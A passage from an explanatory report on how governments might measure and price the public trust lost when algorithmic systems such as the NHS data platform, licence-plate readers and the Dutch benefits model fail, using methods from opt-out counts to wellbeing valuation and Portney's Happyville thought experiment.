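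The health innovation minister, James Frith, then named lost trust as a cost. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes his August letter to a parliamentary committee, in which he reported about 20,000 extra opt-outs when the health service announced the platform and about 60,000 more in the previous four months. He worried that the benefits of the government's ten-year health plan might be out of reach if patients stopped sharing their data. But 60,000 people are about 0.1% of the population, and fewer than a twentieth of the number who opted out in June 2021. The national total of opt-outs had also been growing by up to 9,000 a month before the dispute, so some of the 60,000 might have opted out anyway. Frith blamed the rise on media interest, not on anything the programme had done, though the rise overlapped with NHS England's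 admission.

These opt-outs also harm researchers who had no part in choosing the supplier. A national opt-out stops uses beyond a patient's own care, but the platform mainly helps hospitals treat patients. Someone who opts out because she distrusts Palantir may therefore remove her records from a cancer study while leaving them on the platform. Perhaps for this reason, campaigners turned to formal objections under data protection law. By the end of September, 44,000 people had filed one, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Palantir NHS data platform*.

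In November the government decided to end the contract in 2029 instead of at the 2027 break. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) quotes Frith calling the extra two years "a bridge, not the destination". Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid for the next contract. An independent review led by Imperial College London will deliver its final report in 2029, so ministers will have to write the new tender, due to begin in late 2027, without its final findings on what the platform achieved.

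### Licence-plate readers in American cities

Automatic licence-plate readers photograph passing cars, use machine-learning software to read the plates, and look them up in a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. Many American police forces rent the readers from Flock Safety, whose network also lets a force search other towns' cameras. In 2025 journalists reported that local officers were searching the network on behalf of federal immigration agents. Austin, Texas, let its contract lapse that summer, and Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract soon afterwards, when state officials found that the company had given federal border agents access to Illinois data. Other cities later dropped their contracts too.

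Residents mostly objected to who could search the data, not to errors. Cameras that read every plate perfectly would have caused the same anger, and there were no wrong decisions to compensate. The cities did lose a way to find stolen cars and wanted people, but like London's police, they could count arrests without knowing how many they would have made anyway.

The federal agents' conduct reduced trust in the local police and lost the supplier its contracts, while the agents themselves lost little. Councils could refuse the system, as they can refuse data centres, and they did so fairly early. That probably made the withdrawals cheap compared with the Dutch and Australian ones, where people who objected could stop the system only through a court case or a parliamentary inquiry.

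### The ledger

| System | Promised gain | Compensation | Cost of withdrawal | Trace of lost trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits model (machine learning and strict rules) | Less fraud | Over €1.7 billion in basic payments | €1.1 billion still budgeted to run the schemes | Cabinet resigned; no figure |
| Robodebt (simple rule) | A$4.7 billion | A$587 million, besides A$751 million of refunds | Part of the A$971 million the scheme cost | No figure |
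| Exam grades (statistical formula) | Grades comparable with earlier years | Higher grades | Comparability lost | Other AI projects shelved |
| GP records plan (no AI) | Better planning and research | None | Database not built | About 1.3 million opt-outs in a month |
| NHS platform (data platform with AI tools) | More operations, shorter delays | None | New tender from 2027 | About 60,000 opt-outs and 44,000 objections |
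| Plate readers (machine learning and a lookup) | Stolen cars and suspects found | None for the cancellations | Arrests forgone | Cancelled contracts |

The sums in the table depend more on what the law requires governments to record than on the size of the harm. Governments have to record the damages that courts award to people an agency has wronged. A ministry can at least estimate the cost of withdrawing a system because it has budgets for staff and contracts. But no official has a duty to ask people why they didn't make a claim. England's opt-outs are the exception because patients opted out on a form that the health service had to process.

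The two largest bills came from systems in which AI played a limited part or none. Robodebt applied a simple rule, and in the Dutch affair strict rules and officials caused much of the harm. The two cases mainly show what it costs to apply an unlawful or harsh rule to many thousands of people, and are weaker evidence about AI.

### What remains after a system has gone

Frimpong's note uses the term "AI debris" for the damage that remains after a system is withdrawn, and divides it into six kinds. Capability debris is the skill that staff lost while software did the work. Data debris is the false labels that remain in people's files, and procedural debris is routines that still assume the system's output. Accountability debris is harm for which nobody takes responsibility, and equity debris is harm to particular people that nobody has put right. Legitimacy debris is a general loss of trust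 in the institution, which Frimpong tests for by asking whether outsiders remain sceptical even if the system never affected them personally.

Frimpong suggests measuring the loss of public acceptance through trust surveys, complaints and falling use of a programme, but the note reports no such measurements. Its main evidence of a lasting loss is that the Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The resignation shows that the scandal was serious, but not that trust stayed low. Some voters may even have thought better of a government that accepted responsibility. The other example is Amazon's recruiting tool, which the company dropped after the tool learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Frimpong admits that any lasting effect on Amazon's hiring is an inference, since nobody outside the company has documented it.

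The note is more convincing on why these records are missing. It proposes a checklist for withdrawing a system, including a search for lost trust and a named officer responsible for what remains. An organisation that followed it honestly would create evidence that its opponents could use in court. Frimpong therefore doubts that many would follow it voluntarily, and wants regulators or large buyers to require it, with some legal protection for those who report their failures openly.

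It is still uncertain whether trust recovers. General polls of trust in government can't isolate the effect of these failures, because Robodebt ended just before the pandemic and the Dutch cabinet fell during it. The English opt-out register is the longest record of behaviour, and it has shown no recovery in almost four years. In Pakistan, vaccination picked up about a year after the CIA's ruse became public, but vaccinators there kept asking parents, whereas English patients who have opted out may never be asked again.

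### A list of failures

All six systems became known because something went wrong or because people objected in public. A benefits calculator that has paid people correctly for ten years doesn't lead to a royal commission, and most American towns with plate readers have kept them, which rarely makes the news. The list therefore can't show how often deployments lose public acceptance. It gives a rough idea of what a disaster costs, but a minister would also need to know how likely her own system is to become one. Estimating that would take a register of all deployments, including those that caused no controversy.

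The list also leaves out failures that nobody has discovered. The Dutch model ran for six years, and most of the families it harmed thought they were the only ones. Someone listing quiet successes in 2016 could reasonably have included it.

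## Can the loss be estimated in numbers?

To weigh lost trust against savings, an official has to convert a change in people's beliefs into a sum of money. Researchers have several methods for doing part of this. Nobody seems to have used any of them to price the legitimacy lost by a working AI system, but most of the methods have produced figures for related things.

### Counting what people do

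The most direct way is to count claims, calls or opt-outs. As in the proposed comparison of places with and without police cameras, the analyst subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in an affected one:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

Here A might be the share of the affected group who claim a benefit and B the share in the comparison group, with 0 for the period before and 1 for the period after. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Multiplying the effect by the number of people and by the value of each lost claim gives a cost. The Pakistan vaccination estimates used this kind of comparison. The call-to-shot ratio was meant to improve the count itself by adjusting for the amount of crime.

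The method needs a group that the event didn't affect, and after a national scandal there may not be one. In the Netherlands, Verberk, Hofland and colleagues used official records to count people who were entitled to a benefit but didn't receive it (*Onbenut recht*, "unused entitlement", 2025). Their data cover the years when the childcare benefits affair came to a head but exclude the childcare benefit itself.

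| Benefit | Entitled but not receiving it, earlier | In 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent benefit | 10% (2018) | 12% |
| Healthcare benefit | Almost 11% (2018) | Just over 12% |
| Child budget | Almost 15% (2016) | 8.5% |

An analyst might report a loss of trust from the rent benefit alone and a gain from the child budget alone, although the same office pays both. The rules had changed in the meantime. In 2020 the government relaxed the income limits for the rent benefit, which entitled more households to small sums, which people claim less often. In 2018 officials had corrected earlier mistakes in the child budget and begun to pay some households automatically.

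Verberk and colleagues did not study why people failed to claim. The Dutch policy directorate for benefits, Directie Strategie, Recht & Beleid Toeslagen (2025), names distrust of government and fear of large repayment demands among the reasons, but its list doesn't show how many people each reason applies to.

The count is also hard to convert into money. In 2021 about 196,000 Dutch households missed out on the rent benefit, and the typical household missed €77 a month. If that were also the average, the total would be about €181 million a year. But the treasury kept the money, so society lost much less. The loss is the difference between what the money would have been worth to the tenants and what it was worth to taxpayers.

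### Asking people to choose

An agency can count lost claims only after it has lost them. Before a launch, it can measure people's stated preferences with a choice experiment, in which participants choose between imaginary systems whose features the researcher varies at random.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care*, plans such an experiment on tools that help social workers decide which reports about children to investigate. In simplified form, the method assumes that a system gives each person a certain satisfaction, U:

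U = a × accuracy + b × safeguard + chance

Accuracy is the number of at-risk children, out of every 100 referred, whom the tool catches and social workers alone would have missed. Safeguard is 1 if, for example, the public can find out how the tool works, and 0 if not. The researcher finds the weights a (on accuracy) and b (on the safeguard) that best fit people's choices, and b divided by a is the accuracy they would give up for the safeguard. If b were 0.6 and a were 0.2, they would accept three more missed children in every 100 referred in return for openness. Some of them might want to change their answers if the trade-off were described in those terms.

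The document is a protocol and reports no results, but it acknowledges the method's main flaw, which is that people overstate what they would pay when the choice is hypothetical. Economists have found this repeatedly, and the effect may be larger for public goods. Since most people will never buy an AI system, there are no real purchases to check their answers against.

*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) estimates how many more wrongful rejections people would accept for faster welfare decisions. The researchers told 987 Americans that public servants take eight weeks to decide a claim, and that an AI program would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject between 5% and 30% more claims. For each combination, participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to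 100 (definitely the AI). Dividing the effect of one week saved on these ratings by the effect of one percentage point of errors gives the increase in wrongful rejections that people accepted for each week saved. It was 2.4 points for the Americans and 5 points in a British study about Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit.

These rates imply how bad people think a wrongful rejection is. If they consider a guaranteed saving of one week just worth an extra 5-in-100 chance of one, they think a rejection is about as bad as waiting 20 more weeks (1 ÷ 0.05). The American rate implies about 42 weeks. The two studies used different waiting times and error rates, which may explain part of the gap, but an official who used the wrong country's figure would be off by a factor of about two.

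The averages also hide a difference between claimants, who matter most, and everyone else. Claimants were less willing to let AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points out of 100 in the American sample and 5.7 in the British one. The British participants also said whether each system would raise or lower their trust in government. They expected the systems they disliked most to damage trust most, and errors were more strongly linked to lost trust than slowness was. But the answers ranged from "decrease a lot" to "increase a lot", and nobody knows how many unclaimed benefits correspond to "a lot".

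People may also be tempted to calculate how much accuracy human oversight is worth. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between automated hiring systems. Having a human make the decision raised a system's chance of being chosen by about 27 percentage points. Cutting wrongful rejections of qualified applicants from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5 points, a statistically indistinguishable effect.

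Wang and colleagues warn that their effects are not exchange rates, so their results don't show that a human decision is worth 20 points of accuracy. Each effect is an average, so a minority who care a great deal can move it as much as a majority who care a little. Their respondents were at least judging systems that might be used on them. In *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, Bansak and Paulson surveyed far more people, 9,000, but asked them about decisions on defendants and loan applicants.

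Experiments have also produced different results about which factors matter most. According to Bogiatzis-Gibbons, accuracy had the largest effect in a study of visa and parking permits, while human involvement and explanation mattered more in a medical study. The medical study described accuracy only in vague terms such as "somewhat better", which may have made it seem less important.

### Pricing trust through life satisfaction

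Wellbeing valuation estimates the monetary value of trust without asking people to put a price on it. Researchers ask thousands of people how satisfied they are with their lives, how much they trust various institutions and what they earn. They estimate how much life satisfaction goes with a point of trust and how much with extra income, then divide the first by the second.

Helliwell, Huang and Wang (2016), in *New Evidence on Trust and Well-being*, did this with surveys of about 260,000 people in 32 European countries. A person who trusted the police one point more, on a scale from 0 to 10, rated their life about 0.08 points higher on a similar scale. A rise of one unit in the logarithm of household income, which means multiplying income by about 2.7, went with a rise of 0.50. A one-point fall in trust is therefore as bad as losing this share of income:

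1 − e^(−0.08 / 0.50) ≈ 15%

For a household on £30,000 a year, that is about £4,400.

The UK Treasury uses a fixed price instead. Its *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values one point of life satisfaction, for one person for one year, at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The lower end matches the value that officials already put on a year of good health, and the upper end comes from research on what people would pay for greater life satisfaction, according to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*. In 2024 prices the central figure is £15,920, according to a briefing on the work of Isaac Parkes at the London School of Economics. In June 2026, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, referred MPs to the 2021 guidance (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*).

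At £13,000, a one-point fall in trust in the police costs 0.08 × £13,000 = £1,040 a person a year. For two adults that is £2,080, less than half of what the income method gives for the same household. Even at this lower figure, if a camera scheme lowered trust by a tenth of a point among a million adults, the loss of trust would cost £104 million a year, enough to outweigh the benefits in almost any business case.

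That result rests on the 0.08, which is a correlation. Contented people may be readier to trust the police, and people who live on dangerous streets may be both less contented and less trusting. Helliwell and colleagues allowed for age, health and country, but such controls can't remove every difference between people. Readers should also be cautious because the same researchers value the belief that most people can be trusted at roughly a doubling of household income, and it is hard to believe a change of opinion alone would do that much for anyone.

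The estimated effect of income, the other half of the division, is just as uncertain. Frey and Stutzer (2004), in *Valuing Public Goods*, used the method on terrorism in France, the United Kingdom and Ireland. They found a clear loss of life satisfaction, but thought that expressing it in money required a better measure of how extra income affects life satisfaction. If income had the weaker effect of 0.31 that Helliwell and colleagues found in a different survey, the one-point fall in trust would cost 23% of income instead of 15%. *Valuation of Trust in Government* gives a global figure, a median of about 5,600 international dollars per person per year across 97 countries, but it covers trust in a whole national government, so it is of little use for valuing the effect of one agency's software.

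The £104 million would not qualify as a main estimate under HM Treasury's rules. The Treasury has most confidence in randomised trials and natural experiments, and less in one-off comparisons between people. It advises analysts to use values based on weaker evidence only to test how sensitive a result is, or to describe the effect without putting a price on it. It also warns that small changes in risk are unlikely to show up in life satisfaction.

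The methods give different estimates even when the harm is obvious. The guidance cites research on sewage and water flooding in homes in eastern England, which found that floods lowered people's life satisfaction. Wellbeing valuation gave a higher cost than stated preference for each kind of flood, from 28% higher to more than twice as high. Flooded households know about the flood, whereas many of the people under a benefits algorithm don't know that the algorithm exists.

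### What would it cost to rebuild trust?

A surveyor can value a damaged wall by the cost of repairing it. The equivalent for trust is what the agency would have to spend to bring trust back to its earlier level:

cost per point = money spent on repair / points of trust regained

The published figures closest to an estimate of lost legitimacy are compensation payments. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists disputes over automated benefits decisions and records $20 million for Michigan's unemployment system, or at most about $1,000 for each of the tens of thousands of people the system accused. That amount reflects what the claimants could win in court and does not depend on how much faith everyone else in Michigan lost in the agency.

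The formula also works only if an attempt to regain trust succeeds. In the American police trial, training officers in fairness produced no measurable rise in legitimacy, so the denominator was close to zero and the cost per point had no sensible value. The letters inviting English patients to reverse their opt-outs didn't reduce the total number of opt-outs either.

Repair costs can also overstate the loss. New mistakes inflated the Dutch repair bill. An agency that did the job well would have spent less, though its victims might have lost just as much trust. And if restoring trust in a small town's parking software would cost £5 million, the town might reasonably decide to go without that trust. Repair cost is a fair estimate of the loss only when the repair would work and would be worth doing.

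### Asking experts for a range

When data are missing, analysts sometimes ask experts for estimates. Each expert privately gives a low, a likely and a high figure, the group discusses the reasons, and everyone revises their figures. The analyst then combines the answers and uses the range as well as the middle figure in the calculation.

Police agencies have barely begun to estimate this loss in numbers. Verdone and Matthies (2014), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Public Safety Technology*, report a day-long meeting of American police, corrections and research specialists. The participants said that agencies usually buy technology on word of mouth, and that cost-benefit analysis could still help to organise the pros and cons where hard data are lacking. One participant, Susan Turner, wanted some effort to measure the cost of reduced privacy in decisions about whom to include in a DNA database.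 The participants did not estimate that cost or any other loss of public acceptance.

The estimate can depend on how the analyst averages the figures. Suppose a panel expects a new fraud model to reduce the share of eligible people who claim a benefit by between 0 and 1.6 percentage points, most likely 0.2. A plain average of the three figures is 0.6. A common formula that gives the most likely figure four times the weight of each of the others produces 0.4. Neither method is wrong, and the choice between them can decide whether the model looks worthwhile.

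The choice of experts matters at least as much. Dong and colleagues asked people who didn't claim benefits to predict how claimants would answer, and paid British participants for accurate predictions. The non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI, by 4.2 points in Britain, while British claimants predicted non-claimants' answers almost exactly. Having claimed other benefits in the past, or knowing a claimant, made no detectable difference. A panel of officials and academics would probably make the same mistake, so it should include people who claim the benefit now.

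### How large would the loss have to be?

Break-even analysis needs less information than any of these methods. The agency starts from the gain, which it usually knows, and calculates how large the unmeasured loss would have to be to cancel it. HM Treasury recommends this kind of test, which it calls switching-point analysis, for effects that officials cannot price.

The following example is invented. A fraud-detection model saves a benefits agency £20 million a year. Four million people are eligible for the benefit, and each person who receives it adds a net £1,000 a year to the welfare of society. Take-up is the share of eligible people who claim. The fall in take-up that cancels the gain is:

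d = G / (N × v) = £20 million / (4 million × £1,000) = 0.005

That is half a percentage point. If the model frightens 20,000 eligible people into not claiming, it has done as much harm as good.

The £1,000 is a net figure because a benefit moves money from taxpayers to claimants. Under the weights in the Treasury's guidance, £1 is worth £2.40 to someone in the poorest fifth of the population, so paying such a person about £714 a year produces a net gain of £1,000. The agency should treat its savings with the same care, because money it no longer pays to a fraudster is also a transfer. The example assumes that the £20 million is a real gain to society.

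The agency would have trouble seeing a fall of this size. If take-up is 80% and it surveys 10,000 eligible people, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000) ≈ 0.008

That is 0.8 points, so the survey could easily miss a fall of 0.5. Comparing a survey from before the launch with one from after it widens the margin to about 1.1 points. The agency would need about 100,000 people in each survey to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the fall. Real surveys are much smaller. Dienst Toeslagen (2025), the Dutch benefits office, reached 873 recipients in its latest survey of how people see it, which gives a margin of about three points on a question that divides opinion evenly. Full records would do better, as they did for Verberk and colleagues, but ordinary rule changes can move take-up by a point or two.

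The break-even point also depends on how long people stay away.

| If the fall in take-up... | ...it cancels the gain at |
|---|---|
| Lasts as long as the model runs | 0.5 points |
| Happens once and halves each year, set against one year's savings | 0.25 points |
| Happens once and halves each year, set against ten years' savings | 2.5 points |

In the second row, a fall of 0.25 points costs £10 million in the first year, £5 million in the next, then £2.5 million and so on, for a total of £20 million. Discounting at 3.5% raises the fall only slightly, to 0.26 points. The third row assumes that the model upsets people once, perhaps through a scandal in its first year, and then runs for a decade without upsetting them again. The model is therefore much easier to defend if distrust fades than if it lasts, but the evidence on whether trust recovers is poor.

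The fall in take-up needed to cancel the savings also depends on the value of each claim. In the Dutch data, people entitled to small sums were the most likely not to claim, so distrust might mostly deter people who would lose little money. If each lost claim were worth only £250 to society, take-up would have to fall by two percentage points. If the model deterred the poorest claimants, a fall of less than half a percentage point would be enough.

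An agency can run the same calculation on the chance of a scandal. If a scandal cut take-up by two percentage points and the loss then halved each year, the total cost would be £160 million. The model would not be worth using if the chance of such a scandal were more than one in eight each year. Few officials could say how likely a scandal is, but most would have an opinion on whether the chance is nearer to one in eight or one in a thousand.

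The evidence doesn't settle whether take-up would fall by half a point, the break-even figure. In June 2021 about 2.1% of English patients opted out of sharing their health data, four times that figure. But those patients lost nothing by opting out, while people who give up a benefit lose a great deal. The invented expert panel's answers average 0.4 points by one method and 0.6 by the other. In a case this close, the agency would do better to change the model than to refine the estimate. It could, for example, have a person check each accusation before the letter goes out. If the break-even point had been ten points, the agency could have gone ahead with little worry about take-up.

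The test covers only the losses in the formula. If distrust also made people less honest on their forms or kept them away from other agencies, a smaller fall in take-up would cancel the gain.

### Counting the same loss twice

The methods overlap, so an analyst can't simply add their results. A woman who stops trusting the benefits office may claim nothing, become poorer and feel less satisfied with her life. A wellbeing estimate of lost trust may already include part of the harm from her poverty, so adding the value of the unclaimed benefit would count that part twice.

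To avoid double counting, HM Treasury advises analysts to write out the chain of effects and value each one only once. Its example is a youth programme that makes participants happier, helps some into work and reduces crime. The analyst counts the happiness only for the years of the programme, because the later benefits come through employment, which is valued separately. The existing values for crime already include its effect on victims' health, so the analyst adds nothing more for their wellbeing.

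Counting the cost of repairing trust in an AI system can also lead to double counting. If an agency spends £10 million winning claimants back and succeeds, the total should not also include the claims it would otherwise have lost. When a fraud model wrongly stops a payment, the agency's accounts may record the money as a saving rather than a harm, as Robodebt's did until the refunds.

It is harder to tell whether the value people put on safeguards is separate from the harm done by errors. If people want a right of appeal only because it corrects mistakes, an analyst who has already counted the mistakes should add nothing for its absence. Wang and colleagues tested this with job seekers and found that they valued an appeal almost equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. The same was true of an opt-out and a bias audit. This suggests that people value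 an appeal partly for its own sake, and that some of the loss should be counted separately. But the researchers did not describe any system with an error rate near zero or tell participants how often appeals succeed, so participants may have assumed that appeals correct the same number of mistakes at both error rates.

### One deployer among many

Even a perfect measure of falling trust wouldn't show which deployer caused the fall. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, links trust in the civil service to many things, including satisfaction with services, fair treatment of applications and proper use of personal data. Full Fact's *Is the government on course to raise confidence in the police* (2026) reports that confidence in local police in England and Wales fell from a peak of 79% in the year to March 2016 to 67% in 2025/26. Live facial recognition spread during those years,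 but Sarah Everard's murder was also in the news. The latest figure was also unchanged from the year before, although London's police had been using the cameras increasingly often.

Dividing the blame between agencies is difficult even when the causes are known. Suppose a faulty benefits model alone would lower trust in government by 2 points, and so would a faulty tax model. Together they lower it by 6, because two failures look like a pattern. If each agency counts only the 2-point loss its own model would have caused alone, the total is 4, and 2 points go uncounted. If each counts the 4-point loss it could have prevented by not deploying its model, the total is 8, which is more than the actual loss of 6.

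The right figure depends on its purpose. An agency deciding whether to launch should use the extra loss its own launch would cause, given what others have already done. In this example, that is 4 points for whichever agency launches last. A government dividing a repair bill needs shares that add up to 6, such as 3 each. The example also shows why an agency can't reuse an estimate from another place or year. The same model might cause a modest loss where the public has seen no failures, and twice that loss where it has just seen one.

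Introducing a system first in randomly chosen areas, as the government could do with the camera vans, would help separate the causes. But people in the other areas read the same newspapers, so the comparison would miss any loss of trust that spread across the whole country.

### When the trust score becomes a target

An agency that has found a reliable measure of trust will be tempted to set a target for it. The British government did so for the police. In March 2009 the Home Office scrapped all its central police targets except one, which was to raise public confidence from 46% to 60%, according to a press release carried by Wired-GOV. In June 2010 a new Home Secretary abolished that target too. The government's stated reason was over-centralisation, and it wanted chief constables to have more freedom (UK government, 2010).

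The target lasted little more than a year, too short to show whether it would have distorted the figures. A 2015 review for the UK government described "gaming" and "perverse incentives" under other police targets as well documented, and many forces had gradually dropped their targets by then.

A confidence score mixes several things, so it would be easy to raise for the wrong reasons. *What is trust and confidence in the police?* (Jackson and Bradford, 2010) found in London survey data that overall confidence condensed a range of judgements. *The Trust, Fairness, Presence model of “public confidence”*, which uses surveys from the West Midlands force, divides confidence into trust, fairness and presence. A force judged on one overall number could raise it by sending more officers out on foot without treating people any more fairly. It could also concentrate on neighbourhoods where opinion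 is easiest to shift, which are unlikely to be the ones its cameras scan most.

The agency may even write the survey questions itself. Dienst Toeslagen compiles the questionnaire for its own survey, which covers trust, image and service. That does no harm as long as the results are used only to help the office improve. If its budget or its permission to use an AI system depended on the score, it would have a reason to choose questions more likely to get favourable answers, and a rising score might reflect only a change in the questions. Take-up and opt-outs are harder to manipulate, but an agency could still reduce opt-outs by hiding the opt-out form.

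## Should distrust count when it is mistaken?

Surveys and counts of unclaimed benefits record a loss of trust in the same way whether or not it is justified, so a harmless AI system could show as large a loss of trust as a harmful one. Economists have debated a similar problem for more than thirty years, using an imaginary town whose residents are afraid of their water.

### Trouble in Happyville

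*Trouble in Happyville*, by the economist Paul Portney (1992), asks readers to imagine being the director of environmental protection in a town of 1,000 adults. The drinking water contains a natural substance that every resident thinks may be causing the town's above-average cancer rate. They want an expensive treatment system, and each is truly willing to pay $1,000 a year for it. The director has asked the world's ten best risk assessors to test the substance, including several who work for a campaign group against environmental cancer. All ten find no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses, and would stake their reputations on its being harmless. The director has explained this repeatedly and skilfully, but the residents distrust all government officials and remain frightened.

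Portney asked whether removing the substance is worth $1,000,000 a year, nothing, or something in between. Economists usually measure a benefit by what people would pay for it, which here is $1,000,000, but the benefit is zero if only the cancers prevented are counted.

He then changed the story so that a factory had put the substance in the water and been sued for it. A reader who answered a million could reasonably refuse to make the factory pay a million in damages when the experts still found no danger. A court awards damages based on who did wrong, while an official deciding how to spend money considers what will happen to the residents. Similarly, an AI deployer may have good reason to consider unfounded fears before a launch without owing compensation to everyone who feels them.

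### Why the director might treat the water

Even if there is no danger, the residents are really afraid, and their fear may cost them money. The Center for Public Integrity's *How distrust in government leads to civic engagement* describes a "distrust premium", the extra money people spend because they distrust public services. Some people who struggle to pay their bills spend $50 to $150 a month, or more, on bottled water they don't need. That is $600 to $1,800 a year, so Portney's $1,000 is not far-fetched.

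Residents who wrongly believe their tap water causes cancer may spend money to avoid it, and this spending can justify treating the water even for a director who gives no weight to their beliefs. *Regulation in Happyville* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) compares a populist director, who judges welfare by the citizens' beliefs, with a paternalistic one, who judges it by his own. The paternalist may also invest in the clean-up, because he has to allow for how citizens respond to his decision. Suppose 1,000 residents each spend $600 a year on bottled water and would stop if the town treated the supply, at a cost of $400,000 a year. The town would be $200,000 a year better off, even though the treatment prevents no cancer. Similarly, a benefits agency with an accurate fraud model might pay staff to check the model's accusations if eligible people would otherwise stop claiming.

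The legal scholar Matthew Adler (2004), in *Fear Assessment*, proposed a way to price the fear itself. American safety agencies count deaths, illnesses and injuries in their cost-benefit analyses but almost never fear or anxiety, although the hazards they regulate are often the ones people fear most. Adler would treat fear like a headache or a cough:

value of relief = fear-days avoided × price of a fear-day

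A fear-day is a day that one person spends afraid, and analysts would set its standard price by interviewing people about what they would pay to avoid one. If each Happyville resident is afraid on 100 days a year and a fear-day costs $3, ending the fear is worth 1,000 × 100 × $3 = $300,000, which is one of Portney's numbers "in between". This figure leaves out the part of the $1 million that residents would pay to prevent cancers that the water doesn't cause. The analyst couldn't just add the savings on bottled water, since people who buy it are probably less afraid.

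Fear-days would measure the harm to a claimant who dreads a letter from the benefits office, but not the objection of a man who is unafraid of the police and has concluded that they have no right to scan his face. Much of what a deployer loses when its legitimacy falls comes from judgments like his.

The case for treatment also assumes that treatment would calm people. Happyville's residents distrust all officials, who would presumably run the filters, so if they don't believe the town's tests, they may not believe in its filters either. A deployer that adds a safeguard to an AI system faces the same doubt, and an outside body might reassure people more.

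### Why the director might refuse

Changing the belief could be much cheaper than treating the water. Treatment costs $400,000, while $50,000 of independent testing would end the fear if it persuaded everyone. *Rational Benefit Assessment for an Irrational World* would have government help people form accurate beliefs where they overestimate a risk, and discourage consumption where they underestimate a product's health risks. Portney rules out changing the belief by saying that the director has already explained everything well. Real officials can seldom be sure of that, and a message that fails when it comes from them may succeed when it comes from someone else, as Pakistan's vaccinators hoped when they enlisted religious leaders.

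Counting mistaken fear may also give others a reason to spread it. If the director always spends what frightened people would pay, a company that sells water filters can profit by frightening them. A rival supplier or a hostile government could likewise spread a rumour about an AI system, and the agency would count the resulting loss of trust as a reason to drop the system. Spending on imaginary dangers also leaves less money for real ones. The million dollars might save lives if the town spent it on safer roads.

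Both sides of this argument accept Portney's assumption that the experts are right. But when people in Flint, Michigan, protested about their water, officials insisted that it was safe, and it contained lead and bacteria. If a director is 95% sure of the experts, and the substance would do $20 million of harm a year if the residents were right, the expected harm is $1 million a year. Few AI deployers have evidence as good as ten outside experts in agreement, so most have more reason than Portney's director to treat distrust as a possible warning.

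### Unfounded distrust and unfounded trust in AI

Some Londoners had not fully understood that police cameras don't store every face they scan. A woman who avoids her high street because she thinks they do is much like a Happyville resident. Her detour and worry are real harms. But a clear notice beside the camera would cost almost nothing, so the police should count only the fear and avoidance that remain after a fair attempt to explain.

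Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University of London, argues in *Policing Facial Recognition* (2025) that much criticism of facial recognition cameras rests on misconceptions. One of his examples is ethnic bias. The National Physical Laboratory tested the Metropolitan Police's system with 400 volunteers in a crowd of an estimated 130,000. The software gives each possible match a score from 0 to 1, and the police choose the score at which it raises an alert.

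| Score needed for an alert | False matches, Black people | False matches, white people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.64 (the police setting) | 0 | 0 |

Gikay concludes that bias declined steadily as the score rose and that the system works well at 0.64. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, whose book he quotes, reply that the test showed no bias at that setting only because it produced no errors to compare.

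The table supports part of each argument. Errors became rare as the score rose, so a Black Londoner who expects the cameras to misidentify him on an ordinary walk is mistaken. But wherever the test produced errors, most or all of them affected Black people, so he may be right that any error is more likely to affect someone like him. These counts also depend on who was in the crowd. A survey that recorded only "distrusts the cameras because of bias" would put both beliefs in one category.

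Murray warned that the cameras might keep people away from the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, a celebration of African-Caribbean culture. Gikay also rejects this warning, because an estimated two million people came. That turnout makes a mass boycott implausible, but 1% of the crowd, about 20,000 people, could have stayed at home and been too few to notice in such a rough estimate.

Trust can be unfounded too. Anyone who trusted the Dutch tax office during the childcare benefits affair was wrong, and parents who believed the office didn't make such mistakes had less reason to challenge its demands. In a second hypothetical town, the residents are sure the water is clean and would pay nothing to treat it, but all ten experts find that it causes cancer. If a benefit is worth what people would pay for it, cleaning that water is worth nothing. Almost nobody would accept this, and anyone who rejects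 the rule there needs a special reason to apply it in Happyville.

A theoretical paper, *Regulating an agent with different beliefs*, finds that in many situations the best change in policy depends on how far people's beliefs are from the regulator's, not on whether people overestimate or underestimate the risk. This suggests that an agency should worry about misplaced confidence in its AI as well as misplaced suspicion. Agencies have little incentive to worry about misplaced confidence, because it causes no complaints.

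### Trustworthiness before trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, calls more trust "a stupid aim". She would aim for more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy. She cites the investors who suffered from too much trust when they gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Placing trust well means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in a particular matter. O'Neill might trust a schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. She therefore thinks polls on trust in teachers or politicians are a poor guide, because a sensible person would first ask what they are being trusted to do.

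In her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* she adds that the number of people who trust an institution is no evidence that it deserves trust, just as 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can be wrong about it. Mistrust can be misplaced too. Some parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they wrongly believed it was riskier than measles, which endangered other people's children as well as their own.

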